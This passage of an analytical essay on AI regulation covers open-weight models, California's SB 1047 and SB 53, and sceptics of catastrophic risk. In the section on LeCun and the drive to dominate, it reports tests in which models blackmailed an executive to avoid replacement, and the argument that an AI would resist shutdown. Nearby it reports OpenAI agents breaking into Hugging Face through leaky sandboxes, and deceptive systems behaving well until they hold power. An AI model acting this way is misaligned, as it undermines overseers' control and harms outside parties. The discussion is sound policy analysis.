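### Why the same rule affects open developers differently

Liability law often asks whether a company took reasonable care. The operator of a closed model can keep taking care for as long as it offers the service, by watching for misuse and blocking customers responsible for it. A company that publishes weights has to take nearly all its precautions before release. If a stranger later removes the safeguards and causes harm, a court could hold the developer liable for a change the developer could neither see nor stop. Or it could hold only the stranger liable, who may be anonymous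 or unable to pay.

Licensing also tends to make approval harder to get for open models than for closed ones. An official can later withdraw a closed model from the market, but withdrawing an open model would leave copies on people's computers. A careful official would therefore want stronger evidence before approving an open release. Open-source advocates consider this unfair. Supporters of limits reply that open models are treated differently because developers have less control over them after release.

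### The case for openness

The oldest argument for releasing model weights comes from ordinary software, where outsiders who can read the code find mistakes that its authors missed. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code and send users the correction, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights as they would read code, and people who prefer the flawed version of a model can keep it.

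Openness has a clearer value for research. Scientists need the weights to study a model's inner workings or test how easily its safeguards can be removed, and a company that only sells access can turn away its critics. Companies could instead give the weights only to vetted researchers, which might be enough if someone independent did the vetting. Much research can also be done on smaller or older models, so this isn't a sufficient reason for a company to publish its strongest one.

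Advocates also say open models increase competition, since a business can adapt one cheaply and run it without depending on a supplier's servers. But the business still needs the supplier to publish the next version. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms", and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements.

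Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stresses the danger of concentrated power. His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, rejects the idea that extreme concentration is the only safe path. Few campaigners for limits would say they want such concentration, but a rule that only closed developers could satisfy would push toward it.

The main objection is that weights are of limited use without chips. Someone with two desktop computers can run one copy of Muse Spark Open, while a government with a data centre can run thousands and train a better model. Publishing weights therefore spreads access more than power, and some of those who gain access will be criminals. Even so, no company or government can switch off an open model, which would matter a great deal if the concentration of power Zuckerberg fears came about.

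### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, and found that few studies had measured it. This reasoning is sound, because a model that only repeats a textbook's account of a virus adds little danger, however alarming its answers look.

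How risky a release appears depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with today's tools, and each new open model raises it by half a percentage point. Every release looks nearly harmless compared with the previous model, yet after ten releases the chance is 6%. A regulator would notice the increase only by measuring from a fixed starting point.

The test also favours whoever publishes second. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If an American company had published an equally capable model a week after Zhipu, its marginal risk would have been small, but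 only because Zhipu's release had already added the larger risk.

### What California's SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, put these arguments to the test. The final version applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was mainly concerned with "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer of such a model would have had to:

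- protect it against theft and unsafe modification, and be able to shut it down fully, before training began, as Inside Global Tech explained;
- write a safety protocol, follow it, and show an unredacted copy to the state's attorney general on request;
- keep the model from public or commercial use if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

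The bill's treatment of modified models mattered most to open developers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The original developer's protocol would have had to address their risks. Someone who fine-tuned a model with more computing than that and spent over $10 million, a threshold Pillsbury describes, would instead have become the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own.

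### Which objections were accurate

Open-source advocates were right that the bill made developers partly responsible for what others did to their models. Removing safeguards costs thousands of dollars, far below the $10 million threshold, so the original developer would have had to guard against it. The bill required only reasonable care, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, a kind of marginal-risk test. But nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for a model that anyone could retrain, so a cautious company might have decided not to release its weights.

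Some other objections misdescribed the bill. No clause banned open weights. The shutdown duty covered only models that companies "directly control", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it did not apply to copies on other people's computers. Yet the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that a "kill switch" would make programmers hesitate to build on open models, in case someone deleted the models. Critics who warned that the bill would crush start-ups ignored the $100 million threshold, although start-ups that built on open models could have suffered if large companies stopped publishing them.

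The claim that developers could go to prison had some basis in earlier drafts, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The penalty would have applied only to deliberate lies, and legislators removed it in August.

### Opponents and amendments

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as early opponents of the bill. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

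Legislators changed the bill repeatedly. An early draft exempted developers who could "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, and a later one, which LegiPlex reproduces, required "reasonable assurance" instead. An Assembly committee then proposed dropping the exemption and adding outside audits. In August legislators settled on the duty of reasonable care and abandoned plans for a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They kept a nine-member board, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that at least one member had to come from the open-source community.

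Most of the large opponents stayed opposed after the amendments. This is weaker evidence of antipreneurship than American persistence in the space-weapons talks, because the amendments reduced the original developer's responsibility for modified copies but did not remove it. A developer that published its weights could still object to that in good faith, though a company that published none had less reason to.

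### The veto

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He did not mention open source in his veto message. Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", regardless of where people used a model.

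Newsom made a good point about size. If a developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, a threshold based on training costs may miss the cheaper model. But that would have been a reason to broaden the law to cover more models.

His point about context applies well to a system that screens loan applications, because the danger depends on how a bank uses it. It applies less well to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, especially if the weights are public, because then the developer can't know who will use the model or for what.

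Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. In its statement on the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce also called AI safety regulation "critical" while thanking him for stopping this version. Such statements are easy to make, so what Newsom did next is better evidence of his position.

### What SB 53 changed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The two bills differ most in what they require of anyone who wants to publish weights.

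| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a risky model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban; the developer must publish information about it |
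| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Copies that others modify | Original developer must take reasonable care | No general duty to control them |

SB 53 therefore removed most of what open developers had feared. A company can publish a model and let anyone modify it if the company meets the disclosure rules and describes its safety work truthfully. This also made the law weaker, because a developer that honestly reports a serious danger can usually still release the model.

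By signing the disclosure law, Newsom showed that he wanted a different norm, or at least a milder one, rather than none, so he resembles a competitor entrepreneur more than an antipreneur. The companies are harder to judge, because a business may accept such a law out of conviction or because it fears a stronger one.

### Exemptions, funding and no limits at all

Open-source advocates disagree about what should replace a bill like SB 1047. Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, a clearly antipreneurial position. Others want exemptions, like the one in the EU's AI Act that frees genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption excludes models that pose "systemic risk", a class that includes the most powerful models.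 Someone can support such an exemption and still accept firm limits on frontier AI.

Advocates who ask for public funding aren't resisting a limit by doing so. Both California bills, for example, proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that could help universities and small companies build their own models. But someone who wants such a cluster may also oppose every rule, so it helps to look at what they do when a legislature offers the exemption they wanted.

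### Meta's policy in 2026

Meta was long the best-known large company supporting open-source AI, and in 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". Its policy is now mixed. It released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. In August it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and in October those of the much larger Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training.

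Meta's strongest system, Muse Wonder, remains closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs the company's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. So Meta now accepts in practice that some models are too sensitive to publish, though it wants to decide for itself which ones. Meta's independent board is to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them.

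Zuckerberg still opposes limits that would take that decision away. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's leadership. Ruling out such delays would rule out nearly any serious test before release, so he is an antipreneur on testing despite the board. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that he also asked the government to lower barriers for open models and to keep distillation legal, arguing that people should be free to learn from "anything you can observe".

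### Chinese models and the House report

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, partly because American companies keep their best models closed. In September, for example, Wang said that Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every current Chinese model, but Meta had not decided whether to publish it.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use these Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs acknowledged that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. But they feared a repeat of what happened with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose equipment became so common in rural networks that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace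 it and similar equipment.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs urged the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want businesses to keep a record of the AI components in their products. These are limits on where a model comes from, and the chairs do not oppose openness itself. Their other recommendations include an American open-weight programme. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would also promote American open models.

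The restrictions address some dangers better than others. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines need not send data to China, but it can't easily tell whether training left hidden behaviour in the weights, so keeping such a model out of a power station is a reasonable precaution. The report also describes an attacker who, according to public reports, broke into several South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American purchasing rules would not have stopped the attacker, and an American open-weight model of similar ability might have worked just as well.

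Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download, and the chairs note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to them. Closing the models would slow the spread of new capabilities but would not affect models people have already downloaded.

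## AI scientists who dispute catastrophic risk

Some of the best-known defenders of open models are senior AI scientists who also doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Because opponents of limits often cite them, these scientists are counter-experts, meaning qualified specialists whose public dissent others use against the expert case for a norm. The term applies whether or not the scientist is sincere.

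Yann LeCun is the most prominent AI scientist who disputes catastrophic risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio now warn of disaster, and Bengio was still doing so in November 2026 (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

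### Dissent, amplification and manufactured doubt

Critics sometimes compare AI scientists who dispute catastrophic risk with the experts who defended tobacco. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that cigarette companies knew of the link between smoking and cancer but paid for research and publicity to make it look unsettled. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Some of the same experts later disputed climate change, including the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had overseen $45 million in research grants for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds.

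Dissent can serve an industry without the industry having invented it, so it helps to ask who controls the message.

| | Who controls the message | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere minority dissent | The scientist | The view predates any payment, colleagues can test it, and it changes with the evidence |
| Amplified dissent | The scientist, though an interested party pays for the audience | Lobbying records, sponsored publicity, a few dissenters who get most of the invitations |
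| Manufactured doubt | The interested party | Hidden payments, and internal documents showing that the sponsor believed the danger was real |

No documents like those from the tobacco industry have emerged about these scientists. They have also held their views for years. Andrew Ng, another leading sceptic, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and LeCun published his main argument in 2019. Both worked for technology companies at the time. LeCun has since left Meta and has not changed his mind, although his new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models and would benefit if language models fell short of expectations.

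There is better evidence that companies amplify sceptical scholars than that they influence them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, themselves sceptics, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that opponents of California's SB 1047 included both self-interested companies and scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority. A company can benefit from quoting such scholars without having influenced them.

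The comparison with tobacco is also weak because honest experts have much more room to disagree about extinction risk. Researchers could settle whether smoking causes cancer by counting patients, but they cannot collect comparable data on human extinction.

### What surveys of researchers show

LeCun once wrote that "very few" of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios, in a post that the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces. The largest survey on the subject partly supports him. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. Different groups received different wordings:

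| What is the probability that ... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

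These are rough guesses. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet the researchers who were asked about loss of control gave the higher median. The low response rate adds uncertainty. If nobody who ignored the survey would have answered 10% or more, the true share of researchers giving such an answer would be only 6–8%, though that is an extreme assumption. The answers also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

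LeCun is right that few researchers expect a catastrophe, but many think one is likely enough to worry about. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, doesn't show what proportion of researchers are worried, because its signatories were self-selected.

### LeCun on language models

LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and understand too little of the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a different design, which would choose its actions by predicting their results.

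In talks he has added a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step and can't recover. The probability that an answer of *n* steps is right is then

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With one error per thousand steps, a 1,000-step answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-step answer is almost never right. This calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to a model that can find and fix its mistakes. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, the first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Without corrections, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of getting them all right.

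Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts about scaling. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

Bengio answers by pointing to the pace of progress. In Bengio (2023), *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he reminded a Senate forum that the best model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. He had also told senators, in Bengio (2023), *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match broad human abilities. LeCun is himself trying to build the kind of system he thinks could match them, so his doubts about language models are a reason to expect danger later rather than to rule it out.

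### LeCun on the drive to dominate

LeCun's better argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because evolution rewarded it in social animals, and that machines have no such history.

The usual reply is that a machine might seek power as a means to something else. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes the problem as keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than people. His standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Hinton likewise argues that more control helps with almost any goal. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out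 safeguards. LeCun's own design relies on objectives and guardrails, as The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* explains. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether designers can specify those guardrails well enough before the machine becomes powerful.

Some evidence supports Russell. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, though nobody had programmed them to seek power. The researchers had left the models few other options, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

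Many experts may not have considered the argument. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument's technical name. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that every sceptical respondent in a larger survey has considered the argument and rejected it.

LeCun has not changed his position in response to recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what they were asked and that their "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He may be right about the cause, but an obedient agent that breaks into another company is close to what Russell warns about. Supporters of safety rules also want to require good containment, among other measures.

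### Regulating products instead of research

LeCun wants governments to regulate AI products and leave research and development alone. According to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. The comparison doesn't help his case much, since regulators have to certify an airliner before it carries passengers. A rule that covers only products would also come too late if a model escaped while its developer was still testing it.

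He doesn't oppose all rules. Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023) reports that he told senators that governments should work together on common AI standards. He is therefore an antipreneur on limits to research but not on standards for products.

### Ng's one in ten million

Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and the education company Coursera. On 17 September 2026 he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said that the industry was promoting them to gain publicity and shape regulation (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). His view has changed little since December 2023, when he told a Senate forum that large companies wanted rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million. The median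 answer to the 100-year question in Grace's survey was 500,000 times higher.

Ng has argued in his newsletter that people already control things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and states, and that gradual progress leaves time to fix faults. He also gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and tried to get it to kill everyone, but the model did not use the function. The test was reasonable, but it is weak evidence about later models that can act on their own for hours.

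If Ng's number is right, a year's delay fails the earlier break-even calculation, because it would need to remove 7,500 times as much risk as he thinks exists. But an estimate that low requires extraordinary confidence in the reasoning behind it. If Ng were 99.9% sure of his argument, and the risk were 1% in the case where he is wrong, the overall risk would be at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times his estimate.

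Ng's claim about motives is also doubtful. Hinton replied in October 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which doesn't fit a plot by large companies. Constantin's outlet found that the posts after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 were imitative rather than coordinated. The sceptics also disagree with each other about the warnings. Ng thinks companies use them for publicity, while LeCun told Forlini that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

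Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, instead questions the motives of employees who resign. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that young people who resign know they will attract attention and already have their stock options. That may be true of some of them, but it is not a reason to dismiss their arguments, just as Ng's AI investment fund and seat on Amazon's board are not reasons to dismiss his.

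### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton, have the most developed sceptical position. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and in Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. Their April 2025 essay makes four main claims:

- AI will change the economy over decades, because businesses have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because factories needed new layouts.
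- People using AI will remain about as capable as AI alone in most important tasks, so they can stay in control.
- Organisations will catch dangerous systems early. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to hurry will be shut down long before anyone trusts it with a power station.
- Governments should therefore build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting who can have powerful AI.

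*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect superintelligence soon, disputes six of the essay's theses. Two of these are that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment, that is, without AI actually sharing its developers' intentions.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new model the day it appears. They say so in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

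The claim about people using AI depends on whether the person contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they expect this to be true of few important tasks. Mathematics may be one of those few. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but recalled that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

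Early testing works only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes rise, and a deceptive system could behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. Bengio has answered that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable system will behave as intended. Engineers may solve the problem, but that possibility is a reason to ask for proof of a solution before a dangerous model is used.

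Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle. They argue that estimates of catastrophe have no reliable basis, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The estimates vary enormously. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks the chance that AI seizes control in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Ten per cent is a million times Ng's figure for extinction over a century, although a takeover need not kill everyone. But the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low, and people who reasonably reject the gamble would still be exposed to it if developers went ahead.

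In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor's policy is closer to that of safety campaigners than one might expect from their argument. They support transparency rules and audits, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They oppose licensing and restrictions on open models, which they say would gain only a few months. Those months would be useful if hospitals spent them repairing software, so restriction and resilience can work together. They admit that governments have done little about resilience so far. They are best described as competitor entrepreneurs.

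### Predictions and the record

Some of the sceptics' predictions are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: no language model, however large, will learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | Wrong within about a year |
| LeCun, March 2025: language models retrieve knowledge and can't invent solutions to new problems | Wrong in mathematics |
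| LeCun, March 2025: scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI within two years | Open until March 2027 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events | Disputed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025: economic effects will take decades | Too early to tell |

LeCun has partly changed his view. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because AI companies use software to build better AI. The evaluator METR reported on 20 November 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete half the time, measured largely on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

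Narayanan and Kapoor would object that tasks with checkable answers are the least like professional work. That objection has some merit, and they have the better record on adoption. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited Thompson's observation that economic growth was average and American unemployment was below five per cent. But someone who expected a sudden change in 2028 would also have predicted a year of ordinary growth before it.

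The claim that AI won't meaningfully outperform the best human forecasters is more doubtful. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists it among predictions that are already false or soon will be. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that models would match the best human forecasters around November 2026, but matching them would not refute the claim.

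In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI (Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*). He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is more worried, and argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that recursive self-improvement now looks plausible and that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

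The best evidence so far is hard to check. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress in one, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before listing its shares and redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is right, AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra year of progress. That is a large effect, but it is compatible with both the gradual automation of research that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted and the start of something faster.

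These results weaken the claim that current methods can't go much further. They are less relevant to whether a very capable system would seek power, and an AI that proves theorems may still be easy to control.

### Testimony, vetoes and speeches

Legislators have heard the sceptics directly. In September 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued before the Senate Intelligence Committee for the "rapid and free exchange" of ideas, code and trained models, as NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* records. Ng and Bengio gave statements to Senate forums that December. Congress did not go on to limit frontier AI, but this is weak evidence of who was persuasive, because it had heard both sides and passes few technology laws.

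The French government appointed LeCun to a committee on generative AI in September 2023, two months before it opposed binding rules for large models in the EU's AI Act. He may have influenced that decision, but the French AI company Mistral was also lobbying against the rules, and the government wanted a national champion.

The dates are clearer in 2026. By 11 September, President Trump had already said he had no concerns about extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Ng's interview came six days later and LeCun's in October. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also blamed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's management before LeCun's interview appeared. Officials might have known the two scientists' older views, but the interviews could only add respected names to a position the administration already held.

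Fei-Fei Li is the best example of a critic changing policy. She opposed California's SB 1047, and when Governor Newsom vetoed it, he asked her to help lead a group of experts on AI safeguards. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 included both. Li had objected to SB 1047 mainly because of its effects on open research, and the report she helped write treated catastrophic risks as a serious possibility.

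## Whether AI ethics critiques helped opponents of regulation

Another group of experts dismisses warnings of human extinction but generally wants more regulation of AI. They study the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, and commentators often call them AI ethicists. Some people who want limits on frontier AI suspect that the ethicists have unintentionally helped the technology lobby.

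### What the critics argue

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" in its letter calling for a six-month pause. The paper compares language models to parrots that repeat words without understanding them. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disowned the letter on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, blames present harm on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts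 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's own supporters.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went on to attack the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. In the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace this goal to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that developers use the language of safety to evade accountability. They also make the engineering argument that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. This argument is more useful for policy than the historical one, because where an idea came from can't show whether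 a danger is real.

*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers let powerful people imagine themselves saving humanity while they turn away from actual victims. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief. His arrest is good evidence that AI harms people, but not that talk of extinction distracts from such harm. The forum was the eighth in Schumer's series, and earlier ones had covered jobs, elections and privacy.

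The critics also say that talk of extinction works as advertising because it implies that AI is very powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AGI as central to companies' pitch to investors. That may well be true of claims about AGI in general, but a warning that leads a senator to propose banning the product is poor advertising. A claim that helps a company raise money can also be correct.

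Some of the critics' technical claims have not held up. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to yes-or-no questions. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which such a toy could not have done. But most of what the critics say about present harm still holds, because Williams's arrest was wrong regardless of how capable the newest models are.

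### What they want regulated

Bender told two House subcommittees on 18 October 2023 that discussions of malevolent thinking machines were "a deflection and a distraction" (*Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, 2023). She called them a deflection because they place the danger in the technology instead of in human choices. This isn't quite fair to campaigners for a pause, who blame developers' choices and want to restrict them.

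In the same testimony, Bender asked Congress to make companies disclose when they use automation and what data they train it on. She also wanted a named person or organisation to be accountable for any harm, and a way for people to challenge automated decisions. Data & Society, the research institute that published *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), endorsed the Stochastic Parrots authors' statement and called for government regulation in place of industry self-regulation.

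When these critics oppose a particular limit, they often do so because they think it is too weak. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of AI Now feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies escape liability. The critics are norm entrepreneurs on present harms, but most are closer to competitor entrepreneurs on frontier AI. If enforced, Gebru and Torres's advice not to build systems with undefined uses would restrict developers more than most safety bills would.

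### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that existential risk draws attention away from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into premises, including that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these effects distract from present harm. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first, which is that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did bring in money, people would not necessarily care less about biased software.

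Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one newspaper's style, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

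The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

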